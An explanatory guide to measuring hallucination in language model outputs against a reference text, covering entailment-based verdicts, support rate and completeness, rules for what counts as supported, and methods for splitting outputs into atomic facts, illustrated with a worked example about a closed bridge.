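# How to measure hallucination in language model outputs against a reference text

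## What is being measured: an output, a reference text and the relation between them

A language model writes text, called the output, in reply to a prompt. The prompt often includes source material, such as an article to summarise, search results or a patient's medical record. In that setting, hallucination means content in the output that the source material does not support. To measure it, an evaluator checks each statement in the output against the reference text, which is the material the output should be based on, and reports how much of the output the reference text supports.

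The comparison tests whether the reference text supports the output, not whether the output is true. A correct statement therefore counts as hallucination if nothing in the reference text supports it, and a statement that repeats an error in the reference text passes. Both results make sense given what people use such outputs for, though they can seem wrong at first.

### Why the check is against a text

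People who read a summary will probably not open the original document, so they assume that everything in the summary comes from it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and a system summarized it with a sentence about a "Zac Goldwin" seeking the Labour nomination in 2016. The election was in 2016, but the year does not appear in the article. Both the correct year and the wrong surname came from outside the article, and a reader who has only the article cannot tell which addition is correct.

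The same study shows that text can be unsupported without being wrong. Annotators also checked the summary sentences written by BBC journalists and found unsupported material in 76.9% of them. The journalists wrote these sentences as introductions to their articles and often included true details that the rest of the article lacked.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a chosen collection of documents (a company's manuals, say, or a body of case law) and puts the passages it finds into the prompt. The operator wants answers from that collection, because an answer drawn from the model's general training may describe another company's product or a rule that has since changed. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether models meet this requirement. Each of its 1,719 prompts combines a document, a user's request and an instruction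 to answer from the document alone. The model must leave out what it learned in training, even where that conflicts with the document. The test's second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), changed the judges but kept the prompts.

Clinical notes are often the only reference available for checking a statement about a patient. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) compared a model-written account of a 77-year-old man's hospital stay with the notes in his record. The account listed vomiting among his symptoms, but the automated check found no mention of it in the notes. He may well have vomited, since the record may not support every true statement. Chung and colleagues point out that doctors writing such accounts can draw on bedside conversations and on notes from other wards that the dataset lacks. But a model that had only the record to work from had no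 grounds for saying that he vomited.

Invented numbers are a more obvious danger. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool in Taiwan whose model sometimes supplied an average body temperature that nobody had documented. The developers tightened the prompt and had nurses confirm every note, but they still judged the remaining risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for that task and displayed the patient's vital signs directly.

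Checking an output against a text is also easier than checking it against world knowledge, because a text is finite. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) notes that a specific source is enough to determine whether an output is true to it, whereas general knowledge of the world is hard to collect and encode.

### Faithfulness and factuality

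Researchers distinguish faithfulness, the output's agreement with the reference text, from factuality, its agreement with the world.

An output can be true or faithful to the reference text without being both. Qi and colleagues imagine a source that gives an album's title as "1988" when the real title is "1989". An output that repeats "1988" is faithful but false, while one that gives "1989" is true but unfaithful. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) describe a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. Liu and colleagues expect a summarisation researcher to call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, and a researcher who works on general question answering to call it correct.

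Factuality also depends on when it is measured. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) write world knowledge at time t as W_t. A reference text doesn't change, so a faithfulness score is easier to reproduce a year later. But the score inherits any errors in the text, and no measure of faithfulness will expose them, so an evaluator who doubts the text has to check it separately.

Published work does not always distinguish faithfulness from factuality. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, found that some researchers treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two terms equivalent. Jacovi and colleagues call their result a factuality score, although it measures agreement with a supplied document. Before interpreting a score by its name, it helps to find out what the judges compared the outputs with.

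### Entailment and the three verdicts

"Support" is usually defined in terms of entailment. One text entails another when a reader with ordinary background knowledge who accepts the first must also accept the second. Entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, "The vaccine won approval in 2019" entails "the vaccine won approval", but the second does not entail the first.

That "must" is a little stricter than the definition most researchers cite, which comes from Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006). *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* says that one text entails another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is "most likely true". The guidelines for a later round of that competition, NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), add that the definition assumes a common understanding of language as well as background knowledge.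 Entailment here depends on what readers would infer, so it is looser than proof in formal logic.

Given a reference text R and a single statement a, three verdicts are possible:

- **Supported:** R entails a.
- **Contradicted:** R entails that a is false.
- **Not mentioned:** R entails neither, and so leaves a open.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the two failures with a short news item reporting that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started. The item contradicts the statement that the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021. It neither supports nor contradicts the statement that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, because it does not specify where the trials are taking place.

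Unsupported content is everything that falls under the last two verdicts. (Some definitions are narrower. Liu and colleagues, for instance, count only what the reference makes false.)

The labels vary by field. Belikova and Rykov write "undetermined" for not mentioned, and Chung and colleagues write "Not Addressed". Researchers in natural language inference, the task of training a program to recognise entailment, write "neutral", and they call the first text the premise and the second the hypothesis. The field has produced large training sets, beginning with the 570,000 human-written sentence pairs that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) released with *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Such programs are still used as checkers because they need little compute. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, ran one on 1,800 model-written summaries of clinical trials.

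The line between contradicted and not mentioned is less clear in practice than the definitions suggest. For the patient in the VeriFact example, the automated judge labelled a history of cardiomyopathy "Not Supported", with the explanation that the notes did not mention the condition. Under the definitions above, this is a case of not mentioned. The error does not affect a count of unsupported content, which includes both verdicts, but it would distort a breakdown between them.

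### Atomic facts, support rate and completeness

Evaluators split an output into atomic facts and give each one a verdict, because a paragraph can be right about nine things and wrong about a tenth, and a single sentence often has the same problem. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) defines an atomic fact as a short sentence conveying one piece of information. Some papers call it a claim or a proposition.

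Once each atomic fact has a verdict, the basic measure is a fraction:

support rate = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts in the output

The support rate, also known as factual precision, is the fraction of an output's factual statements that the reference text supports. The VeriFact account of the 77-year-old was split into 30 statements, and the judge found 27 of them supported, so its support rate is 27/30, or 90%. Every statement has the same weight, so a wrong date lowers the rate as much as a wrong diagnosis. An output with no factual statements, such as a refusal to answer, has no support rate, and Min and colleagues leave refusals out of their average.

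A system can easily get a high support rate by writing very little. Maynez and colleagues observed that a document always entails its own first sentence, so a summarisation system that copied only that sentence would score perfectly. Jacovi and colleagues describe a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document fully supports this answer, but the answer is useless because it doesn't explain the fall.

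The remedy is a second fraction that runs the other way. A key fact is a fact in the reference text that a complete output ought to contain, and

completeness = key facts that the output conveys ÷ all key facts in the reference text

To measure completeness, also known as factual recall, the evaluator checks whether the output entails each key fact in the reference text. For the support rate, the evaluator instead checks whether the reference text entails each fact in the output. In medicine, completeness can matter as much as the support rate. A 2026 scoping review, *Large language models in healthcare*, warns that leaving out safety-critical information, such as a reason not to give a drug, may do as much harm as making something up.

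The two fractions have different denominators, and so do the corresponding error rates. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors compared model-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. They found 191 hallucinations in 12,999 note sentences and 1,712 omissions in 49,590 transcript sentences. Dividing by every transcript sentence, relevant or not, makes omissions look rarer than dividing by key facts would, so subtracting the omission rate from 100% does not give completeness.

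A hallucination rate also needs defining, because it can mean either the share of atomic facts that are unsupported, which is one minus the support rate, or the share of outputs that contain any unsupported fact. The VeriFact account has a rate of 10% in the first sense. In the second sense, it counts as one hallucinated output. Jacovi and colleagues would score it zero, because their judges fail a response for a single ungrounded claim.

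### How the word came to mean this

Ji and colleagues recount that computer vision researchers used "hallucination" first, as a positive term for filling in detail missing from an image. In work on text, the word was first used to criticize machine translation. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material", and showed that many common designs of translation system could produce them. Later studies found that a misspelling or a change of capitals in the source sentence could be enough to cause one. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) separated outputs detached from the source from "oscillatory" ones, which repeat a phrase. These failures were so gross that anyone who could read both languages would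 spot them at once.

Hallucinations in summaries were harder to notice, because the text was fluent and on topic and the error was a name or a year. Maynez and colleagues therefore defined a hallucination as any span of words that the document does not support, and they distinguished two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material from the document, while extrinsic ones add material from elsewhere. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries they examined, from systems of 2020 and earlier, contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were also false. Maynez and colleagues were still willing to accept additions that were true and improved the summary.

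In 2022, Ji and colleagues applied the two terms to other tasks and changed their meaning. Their survey defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that the source can neither confirm nor refute. The two versions usually agree, but not always. One system in the 2020 study called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues classed this as intrinsic because Khan and the office both appear in the article. But they also say the article doesn't confirm that he is a former mayor, which would make the hallucination extrinsic under the later definition. The three verdicts follow the later definition.

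When people began asking chatbots questions without attaching a document, the meaning of "hallucination" widened to cover any fluent falsehood. Evaluators who judged whole texts had to either fail a long output for one bad detail or use a label like "partly supported", on which judges tend to disagree. In 2023, Min and colleagues instead judged each fact separately, an idea with roots in summarisation research from 2004. They defined the test as whether a source the user trusts supports the fact, rather than whether the fact is true universally.

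### The running example

The example below is small enough to work through by hand. The reference text is a short news item:

> Harlow Bridge closed on 3 March after inspectors found cracks in two of its eight supports. Repairs are expected to cost £4 million. No one was hurt.

A model that received this item and a request to summarise it might write:

> Harlow Bridge closed in March after inspectors found cracks in a quarter of its supports. Heavy lorries caused the cracks. Repairs will cost £4 million and finish by summer.

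The output has three sentences and five atomic facts:

1. Harlow Bridge closed in March.
2. Inspectors found cracks in a quarter of the bridge's supports.
3. Heavy lorries caused the cracks.
4. Repairs will cost £4 million.
5. Repairs will finish by summer.

The facts are worded slightly differently from the output. "Its supports" has become "the bridge's supports", and the fifth fact now has a subject. This rewriting is called decontextualisation, and it lets each fact keep its meaning when read alone. The bridge and the news item are invented, so nobody can check any of the five facts by looking up the bridge.

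To score this output, or many like it, an evaluator first writes down a rule for what counts as supported. The evaluator then splits the output into atomic facts, a step called decomposition, and gives each fact to a verifier, the person or model that compares it with the reference text and returns a verdict. The evaluator also checks statements that follow from the facts, singly or together, but don't appear in the output, and looks for key facts in the reference text that the output lacks. To repair the output as well as score it, the evaluator removes the unsupported facts and checks what remains. Human judges label a sample of the same material to show how reliable the verifier is. The evaluator reports a rate, along with its unit and the rule for what counts as supported.

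## Writing the rule for what counts as unsupported

Before scoring the Harlow Bridge summary, an evaluator has to decide how far a fact can go beyond the wording of the news item and still count as supported. The same five facts give a support rate of 20%, 40% or 60%, depending on that decision.

### Four possible rules

Under the strictest rule, a fact counts as supported only if the reference text states it, apart from small changes of wording. "Harlow Bridge closed in March" passes, because the news item gives the date as 3 March and the output only drops the day. The other four facts fail. Judges have little room to disagree under this rule, and a program can do much of the checking by matching words and numbers. The rule suits drug doses, quotations and contract terms, where any paraphrase is a risk, but not most summaries, because, as Maynez and colleagues note, a summary writer is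 meant to use different words from the document's author.

A looser rule accepts any claim that follows from the meaning of the reference text, using only language and arithmetic and no outside knowledge. The second fact now passes as well, because two supports out of eight is a quarter. This rule makes sense for regulations and technical specifications, whose readers may not share the evaluator's assumptions.

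Most writing leaves out obvious things, so a third rule also allows common knowledge. Under this rule, a text about Algerians in Paris supports a statement about Algerians in France, even if the text never says that Paris is in France. This rule suits news summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. It makes no difference to the bridge summary, because common knowledge about bridges doesn't establish what caused these cracks or when the repairs will finish.

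The last option is to accept any claim that is true in the world. This rule works well for general questions that no single text settles, where users want a correct answer. But it measures factuality rather than faithfulness, and it is useless when the evaluator has no source besides the reference text, as with the invented bridge or most internal company documents.

The fourth fact, "Repairs will cost £4 million", is a separate case because the news item says only that repairs "are expected to cost" that much. An evaluator who treats the two phrases as equivalent counts this as a third supported fact.

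| Atomic fact | Stated | Entailed, with or without common knowledge | Entailed, reading "expected to cost" as "will cost" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closed in March | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Cracks in a quarter of supports | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Heavy lorries caused the cracks | No | No | No |
| 4. Repairs will cost £4 million | No | No | Yes |
| 5. Repairs will finish by summer | No | No | No |
| Support rate | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |

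### How much background knowledge to allow

Common knowledge needs a limit, or a generous judge could use it to justify almost anything. Research on textual entailment offers a definition. Let R be the reference text, a the atomic fact and K some background knowledge. Then R entails a if there is some K such that

R and K together entail a, but K alone does not.

In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues had annotators use this definition to check model-written summaries, biographies and search-engine answers. In their worked example, the reference text states that boiling water spilled on Max's hand and seriously injured him, and K is the fact that water boils at 100°C at sea level. The text gives no temperature and K doesn't mention Max, but together they entail that water hotter than 80°C spilled on Max's hand, so that statement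 is supported. The statement that water reaches its boiling point at 100°C is true but unsupported, because K alone entails it and the text contributes nothing.

Without the condition on K alone, a model could raise its support rate with truisms, for example by adding to its summary of the bridge item that bridges carry traffic and that repairs cost money.

Taken literally, the rest of the definition requires only that some suitable K exist. An evaluator could choose "when bridge supports crack, heavy lorries are the cause" as K, and the third fact would pass. K therefore has to be something that readers actually know. Cattan and colleagues told annotators to rely on the reference text and their own common knowledge. They could search the web for the meaning of a term such as "six-under-par", but not to confirm content that the text lacked.

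Common knowledge also varies between readers. Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, point out that a New Zealander who reads that Phil Rudd is from Tauranga can infer that he is from New Zealand, while most other people have never heard of the town. Similarly, a chemist knows that ferrous sulfate heptahydrate and FeSO₄·7H₂O are the same substance. Korman and colleagues therefore define entailment relative to a group. They say a text entails a statement if a typical member of the group who reads the text would be justified in inferring the statement. An evaluator who adopts this definition has to name the group. A hospital summary written for cardiologists may contain inferences that they would accept at once but a layperson could not follow.

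Korman and colleagues also reject the "most likely true" standard in the definition that most researchers cite. Suppose a text reports that John entered a raffle with a million tickets. A reader would be right to infer that John most probably lost, but the text doesn't entail that he lost, because it doesn't say who won. Their own definition drops the reference to probability. Similarly, someone who reads that the bridge repairs are expected to cost £4 million may well conclude that they most probably will, which is enough under the older definition but not under the revised one. The revised definition is better for measuring hallucination because readers are likely to miss an error that is a plausible guess.

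### Whether everyday inference can be delimited

Linguists have disagreed about whether anyone can clearly define the range of inferences that readers make. In 2005, Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch argued that these inferences come in three well-defined kinds and a vaguer fourth. The first is strict entailment. The second is conventional implicature, which particular words carry, as when "even John passed" suggests that John was unlikely to. The third is conversational implicature, which readers draw by assuming that the writer is being cooperative. If a writer reports that most passengers survived a crash, readers will infer that some died, since otherwise the writer would have said that all survived. The fourth kind relies on general knowledge of the world. Zaenen and her co-authors complained that some examples in the first textual entailment competition fitted none of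 the four.

Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, preferred to rely on ordinary readers. In *Robust Textual Inference*, Manning (2006) described the task as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", using common sense where needed. Course slides from Stanford University (2012) take the same informal approach but allow only short steps, not long chains of deduction.

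Manning's standard is easier for evaluators to apply, since few annotators could sort implicatures by type. But the older distinctions show where annotators are likely to disagree. For example, the news item reports cracks in two of eight supports, and many readers will assume that the other six are sound. This conversational implicature could be wrong, because the inspectors may not have reached the other six yet. A written rule should specify whether such inferences count as supported. They probably shouldn't if the output will inform decisions about safety.

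### The "according to" test

Annotators can apply much of this without learning any theory by using a test from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement s is Attributable to Identified Sources if a typical listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s", where P is the source. For example, "According to the news item, inspectors found cracks in a quarter of the supports" sounds right, but "According to the news item, heavy lorries caused the cracks" is plainly wrong. The test also rules out truisms that the source doesn't support, since nobody would cite the report of Max's injury for the boiling point of water.

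The full definition also requires the system to identify the source. The statement must be interpretable in its context and make a claim that can stand alone, so a question cannot meet the standard. Whether a statement is true can also depend on when it is made. For example, "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false for the first 15 years after his death. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whether an output was interpretable before they saw the source, because annotators who could see it tended to fill in whatever was unclear.

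Some cases remain hard. One of their examples gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement to check is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but a judge also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to apply the test strictly and to fail any output that was misleadingly worded or lacked important context. An output can therefore fail even if it follows logically from the reference text. If two of the bridge's supports have cracks, it follows that one does, but a summary reporting "cracks in one support" would mislead readers.

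Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave factuality out. They treat the quality of the source as a separate matter for a separate measure.

### Facts that are true but unsupported

The most persistent objection to judging outputs only against the reference text is that it penalises models for adding correct information. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker" and a summary that calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name were correct, and they would help a reader who didn't know who he was. Cao and colleagues argue that evaluators should not treat such additions like inventions.

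They also measured how common such additions were by labelling 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 news summaries by BART, a summarisation model of the time. The articles supported 1,921 of these items. Another 441 were unsupported but true, 421 were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm online, and the remaining 55 misused material from the article. Maynez and colleagues had found a far higher share of false additions, but they examined older systems and marked whole spans of text rather than individual names and numbers.

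These figures also support the strict view. Names and numbers from outside the article were true only about half the time, and Cao and colleagues had to use Wikipedia and Google to tell which were true. Strict evaluators count even the true additions as hallucination, because accepting them would reward the model for guesses that happened to be correct, and later guesses may be less accurate.

Maynez and colleagues reported in 2020 that researchers had no consensus on whether a true fact missing from the reference text counts as a hallucination. The answer depends partly on what the summary is for. A newspaper may want its readers to know who Juncker is, whereas a lawyer summarising a witness statement must not add anything the witness left out. An evaluator can accommodate both positions by first judging whether the reference text supports each fact, then checking whether the unsupported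 facts are true and reporting the true ones on a separate line. This keeps the support rate a measure of support alone, while distinguishing Juncker's real job title from an invented one.

Judges need to be told explicitly about true additions, because these are easy to overlook. In a 2024 test, one summary described Chris Hadfield as a retired astronaut. He is retired, but the article called him only an astronaut. Human annotators had marked the claim as absent from the article, but an automated verifier passed it.

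### Hallucination relative to what

Two recent proposals for a general definition of "hallucination" disagree. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's input or training data, and a factual error as output inconsistent with the world. Under these definitions, a model that repeats a popular myth from its training data makes a factual error but does not hallucinate, and a controversial statement is not a hallucination if the training data contains evidence for it.

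Liu and colleagues instead let the evaluator choose a reference world model W, which could be a document, a database or the state of a chess game, and a conflict policy P, which determines which source to follow when sources conflict. Each claim c in the output is then true, false or unknown relative to W and P. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false, so the popular myth counts as a hallucination if W is the real world.

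The separation in *HalluLens* is useful for improving a model, because better retrieval may fix a factual error, while a failure to follow the input needs a different fix. But outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues had to build their questions from Wikipedia and assume that the models had seen it. When there is a reference text, only the part of their scheme about the input applies. They call any inconsistency with the input "intrinsic", including unsupported additions, which gives the word a third meaning.

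The scheme from Liu and colleagues fits a reference text more easily, with W as the text, but its "unknown" category causes a problem. Nothing in the news item makes the claims about lorries and summer false, so on the plain reading of their definition the bridge summary contains no hallucination. That seems wrong for a summary. In their own summarisation example, they avoid this by treating the article as a complete description of events. If a complete account of the bridge closure doesn't mention lorries, perhaps lorries had nothing to do with it. But no news item is complete, and an evaluator who assumed otherwise would have to mark every omitted detail as false. It is simpler to count unknown claims as unsupported and say so.

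The conflict policy is worth keeping because retrieved passages often disagree. For example, an early report may give a repair cost of £4 million and a later one £6 million. Without the policy, the verdict on a claim of £4 million depends on which report the judge reads.

### Two, three or five labels

The simplest set of labels is "supported" and "not supported". Cattan and colleagues use these two, so facts the text contradicts and facts it doesn't mention both count as not supported. Two labels are enough to calculate a support rate. A third label would separate facts that contradict the text from facts added to it, which may need different fixes.

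*HalluMeasure* (Akbar, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) uses five labels: supported, contradicted, absent, partially supported and unevaluatable. "Absent" means not mentioned in the source. The paper avoids the usual term "neutral" because it can make these errors seem milder than contradictions, when many of the worst hallucinations are entirely new content. "Partially supported" covers small errors. If the source reads "According to the company, their revenue increased" and the output states that revenue increased, the claim is partially supported, because the output presents the company's claim as fact. "Unevaluatable" is for questions and anything else that makes no claim. With these labels, the bridge summary would probably have two supported facts, one partially supported (the repair cost) and two absent.

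More labels give more detail, but people find them harder to apply consistently. Akbar and colleagues had annotators label 400 claims from summaries of technology news, and agreement on the main labels was 0.44 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Cattan and colleagues used two labels and reached between 0.67 and 0.78 on a similar scale. They also used smaller units of text and trained their annotators closely, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that extra labels lower agreement. Akbar and colleagues also sorted the errors into ten types, such as exaggeration and wrong numbers, and more than half ended up under "other".

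The extra labels don't change their headline score either, because they count every label except "supported" as a failure. Taken literally, this rule also fails questions, which seems harsh. Three labels are a reasonable default, with a note beside any fact that narrowly fails.

### Opinions, hedges and refusals

If a text reports Cooper's opinion that drone technology is under-regulated, it supports "Cooper thinks drone technology is under-regulated" but not "drone technology is under-regulated", because a reader can accept that Cooper holds the opinion without sharing it. If the text itself expresses the opinion, as a film review does, the "according to" test works as usual. An opinion of the model's own that it adds to the output is unsupported.

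An output may be less certain than its source, but not more certain. "Repairs may cost £4 million" is safe, while "will cost" goes further than the news item. Akbar and colleagues treat such shifts as errors, along with exaggerations such as "revolutionize" for "significantly improve". A single rule for news and medical notes is easier to apply, and a strict rule is safer. Leniency is defensible for the repair bill, since any statement about a future cost is a forecast and most readers will take it as one. But it would be dangerous in a medical note, where changing "expected to recover" to "will recover" could lead a family to make different plans.

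Liu and colleagues add that splitting an output into claims must not remove its hedges, since "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true". The hedged claim still needs support. "Heavy lorries may have caused the cracks" is hard to prove false, but nothing in the news item supports it. If hedging were enough to pass, a model could insert "may" everywhere and score 100%.

Refusals have no support rate, so they need to be counted separately, as Bang and colleagues do. They tested two 2024 models on short factual questions without giving them any document. Llama-3.1-8B refused 83% of the questions, while GPT-4o refused 4%. Their error rates on the questions they attempted were similar, at 48% for Llama and 45% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o answered 53% of all the questions correctly and Llama answered 9% correctly.

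The rule needs an exception for partial refusals, such as "The article does not give a completion date." This is a claim about the reference text, and a judge can check it by reading the text. But a text does not entail its own omissions, so a judge who applies entailment mechanically will mark the sentence as unsupported even when it is accurate and useful.

### A rule to adopt

The following rule is for summaries and document-based answers, and an evaluator can give it to human judges or put it in a verifier's prompt:

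> Read the whole reference text as its intended readers would, using common knowledge but looking up only the meanings of words. Mark a fact **supported** if someone who accepts the text must also accept the fact, but don't count general truths that need no help from the text. Mark it **contradicted** if someone who accepts the text must reject it, and **not mentioned** in all other cases, even if you know it is true. A supported fact may be vaguer or less certain than the text if it does not mislead, but it may not be more precise or more certain, so "expected to" does not support "will". Hedged statements need support like any others, and an opinion that the text attributes to someone must keep that attribution. A statement that the text omits something is supported if the text does omit it. If passages conflict, follow the most recent. Leave out questions and complete refusals, and report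 how many there were.

Under this rule, the first two facts in the bridge summary are supported and the other three are not mentioned, so its support rate is 2/5, or 40%.

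## Splitting the output into atomic facts

The bridge summary scores 2/5 because the evaluator split it into five facts. Another evaluator could split the same three sentences into four facts, or ten, and get a different score while agreeing with every verdict. Decomposition sets the denominator and determines what the verifier checks, so a mistake at this step affects the final rate.

### The steps

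FActScore (Min et al., 2023), the method that made atomic facts popular, splits an output in two steps. A program divides it into sentences, then a language model, given instructions and a few worked examples, rewrites each sentence as a list of short facts. Later methods add steps for sentences that contain nothing to check or make no sense outside their paragraph. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a fuller version called Claimify, which uses a separate prompt for each step after sentence splitting.

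The first step is still to split the output into sentences, but each sentence is now kept with some of the sentences around it and any headings above it. This context can determine whether a bullet point makes a factual claim. For example, "Investing in renewable energy sources" is advice if the line above the list recommends steps for businesses, but a factual claim if that line introduces what one company did last year.

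Next, the model removes content that cannot be checked. It discards some sentences whole and trims others, so "the iconic American flag" becomes "the American flag". Claimify was designed for fact-checking against the web, which cannot establish whether a flag is iconic. When measuring hallucination against a reference text, the filter can remove questions, greetings and complete refusals, but it should keep opinions, because under the rule adopted earlier an added opinion that is missing from the reference is unsupported content. If the bridge summary had called the closure "scandalous", Claimify would probably have deleted the word, and the addition would not have been counted.

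The third step resolves ambiguity. In "They will update the policy next year", the reader needs to know who "they" are, which policy it is and which year. Other sentences have an unclear structure. For example, a sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at two companies could mean that it advanced both at each company, or one at each. Claimify prompts the model to judge whether a group of readers would probably agree on one reading, given the surrounding text. If they would, the model rewrites the sentence to make that reading explicit. If not, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.

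Discarding vague sentences is reasonable for a fact-checker designed to give no verdict rather than a wrong one. But it removes them from the denominator of a support rate, and they may be the least supported sentences. An evaluator who discards them should report how many there were.

Claimify's last prompt splits each sentence and decontextualises the pieces, with any words inferred from the context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets help human checkers, because inferred words are more likely to be wrong than copied ones.

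These steps are easy to apply to the bridge summary. There is nothing to discard, and the result is the five facts already listed. "By summer" doesn't specify a year, but nearly everyone would take it to mean the summer after the closure.

### Testing the split

A list of facts can misrepresent the output it came from, so Metropolitansky and Larson propose three tests for such lists. They tried the tests on 396 answers that Microsoft Copilot wrote from web searches, using a 2024 version of GPT-4o both to split the answers into facts and to judge the results.

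The first test is whether the source sentence, the surrounding text and the user's question together entail each extracted fact. The sentence alone would entail fewer facts, since decontextualised facts include names and dates from elsewhere. Claimify and VeriScore, a 2024 method, both passed on 99% of their facts. SAFE, which extends FActScore's instructions, passed on 97%, and DnD, which splits and decontextualises in a single prompt, passed on 89%. The model that judged entailment disagreed with the researchers' labels on only 5 of 80 sampled facts, although it was judging its own work and could have been lenient.

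A method can pass the entailment test by extracting very little, so the second test is coverage. The judge breaks each sentence into small elements, marks which ones are verifiable, and checks whether each element appears in the extracted facts. A good split of "the iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" keeps both numbers and leaves out "iconic". VeriScore covered 56% of the verifiable elements, Claimify 88% and DnD 92%. DnD did well partly because it kept nearly everything, including about 80% of the unverifiable elements.

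The third test, of decontextualisation, is based on the observation that people are poor judges of how much context a fact needs. Suppose a sentence reports that John Smith defended government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete on its own, but if a search found Smith opposing the regulation of AI, a checker would wrongly call the fact false. By contrast, a fact about "the court" that halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency doesn't need to name the court, because only one court fits that description.

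Metropolitansky and Larson therefore measure whether the missing context changes the verdict. For each fact C, they write a second version, C_max, with as much context as possible, and search the web separately for evidence on each. The result is bad if only one version is supported, or if both are supported but the evidence for C does not support C_max. For example, a page about a building architect called Miller could support the claim that Miller "has been described as an architect", when the original sentence was about the architect of an immigration policy. About 81% of Claimify's facts gave good results, against 78% to 79% for the other three methods, so the methods differ much less on this test than on coverage.

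The same test needs no web search when the reference text is fixed. The evaluator gives the verifier both versions of a fact and checks whether the verdict changes. The verdict will rarely change if the text is one short news item about one bridge, but it may change often if the text is a set of retrieved passages about several bridges.

### What to count as one fact

These tests don't determine how large a fact should be. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares three answers using a sentence about the population of France.

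| Method | Unit | Units extracted from "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Sentence that keeps its modifiers | As of 2026, the population of France, excluding overseas departments, was 64.5 million | 1 |
| RefChecker | Triple (subject, relation, object) | France, has population of, 64.5 million; that population, recorded in, 2026; that population, excludes, overseas departments | 3 |
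| TriQua | Triple with qualifiers | France, has population of, 64.5 million; qualifiers for the year and the exclusion | 3 |

If the year is wrong, VeriScore's single unit fails and the sentence scores 0/1, although most of it was right. RefChecker, another method from 2024, would fail one of its three triples. But its first triple omits the date and the exclusion, so a verifier that finds a different figure for another year may fail that triple too. TriQua sends the triple and its qualifiers to the verifier together, and the verifier marks which part is wrong. Each part counts as one unit in the score, so a wrong year gives 2/3. If a text reports that Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there, both trophy triples may carry the qualifier "played for Corinthians", which TriQua counts only once.

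Liu, Thoma and Rettinger scored 157 biographies written by ChatGPT with all three methods and compared the results with human annotators' scores. They repeated this with each of five language models doing the splitting and checking, and the table gives the range across the five. Correlation is Pearson's r, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and error is the average distance from the human score.

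| Method | Correlation with human scores | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 0.86 to 0.90 | 8.5 to 10.1 |
| VeriScore | 0.88 to 0.89 | 8.7 to 9.0 |
| TriQua | 0.89 to 0.91 | 7.9 to 8.5 |

TriQua had the smallest error with every model, though usually by less than one point. The comparison also somewhat favours small units, because the human scores are shares of FActScore's atomic facts. When TriQua counted each triple and its qualifiers as one unit, its error with the largest Qwen model rose from 8.2 to 9.2 points, slightly worse than VeriScore's. Biographies also suit triples because they consist largely of people, places and dates. On LongFact, a set of answers about more abstract subjects, a judge model found that 93% of RefChecker's triples were faithful to the output, compared with 99% on the biographies. TriQua stayed above 98%.

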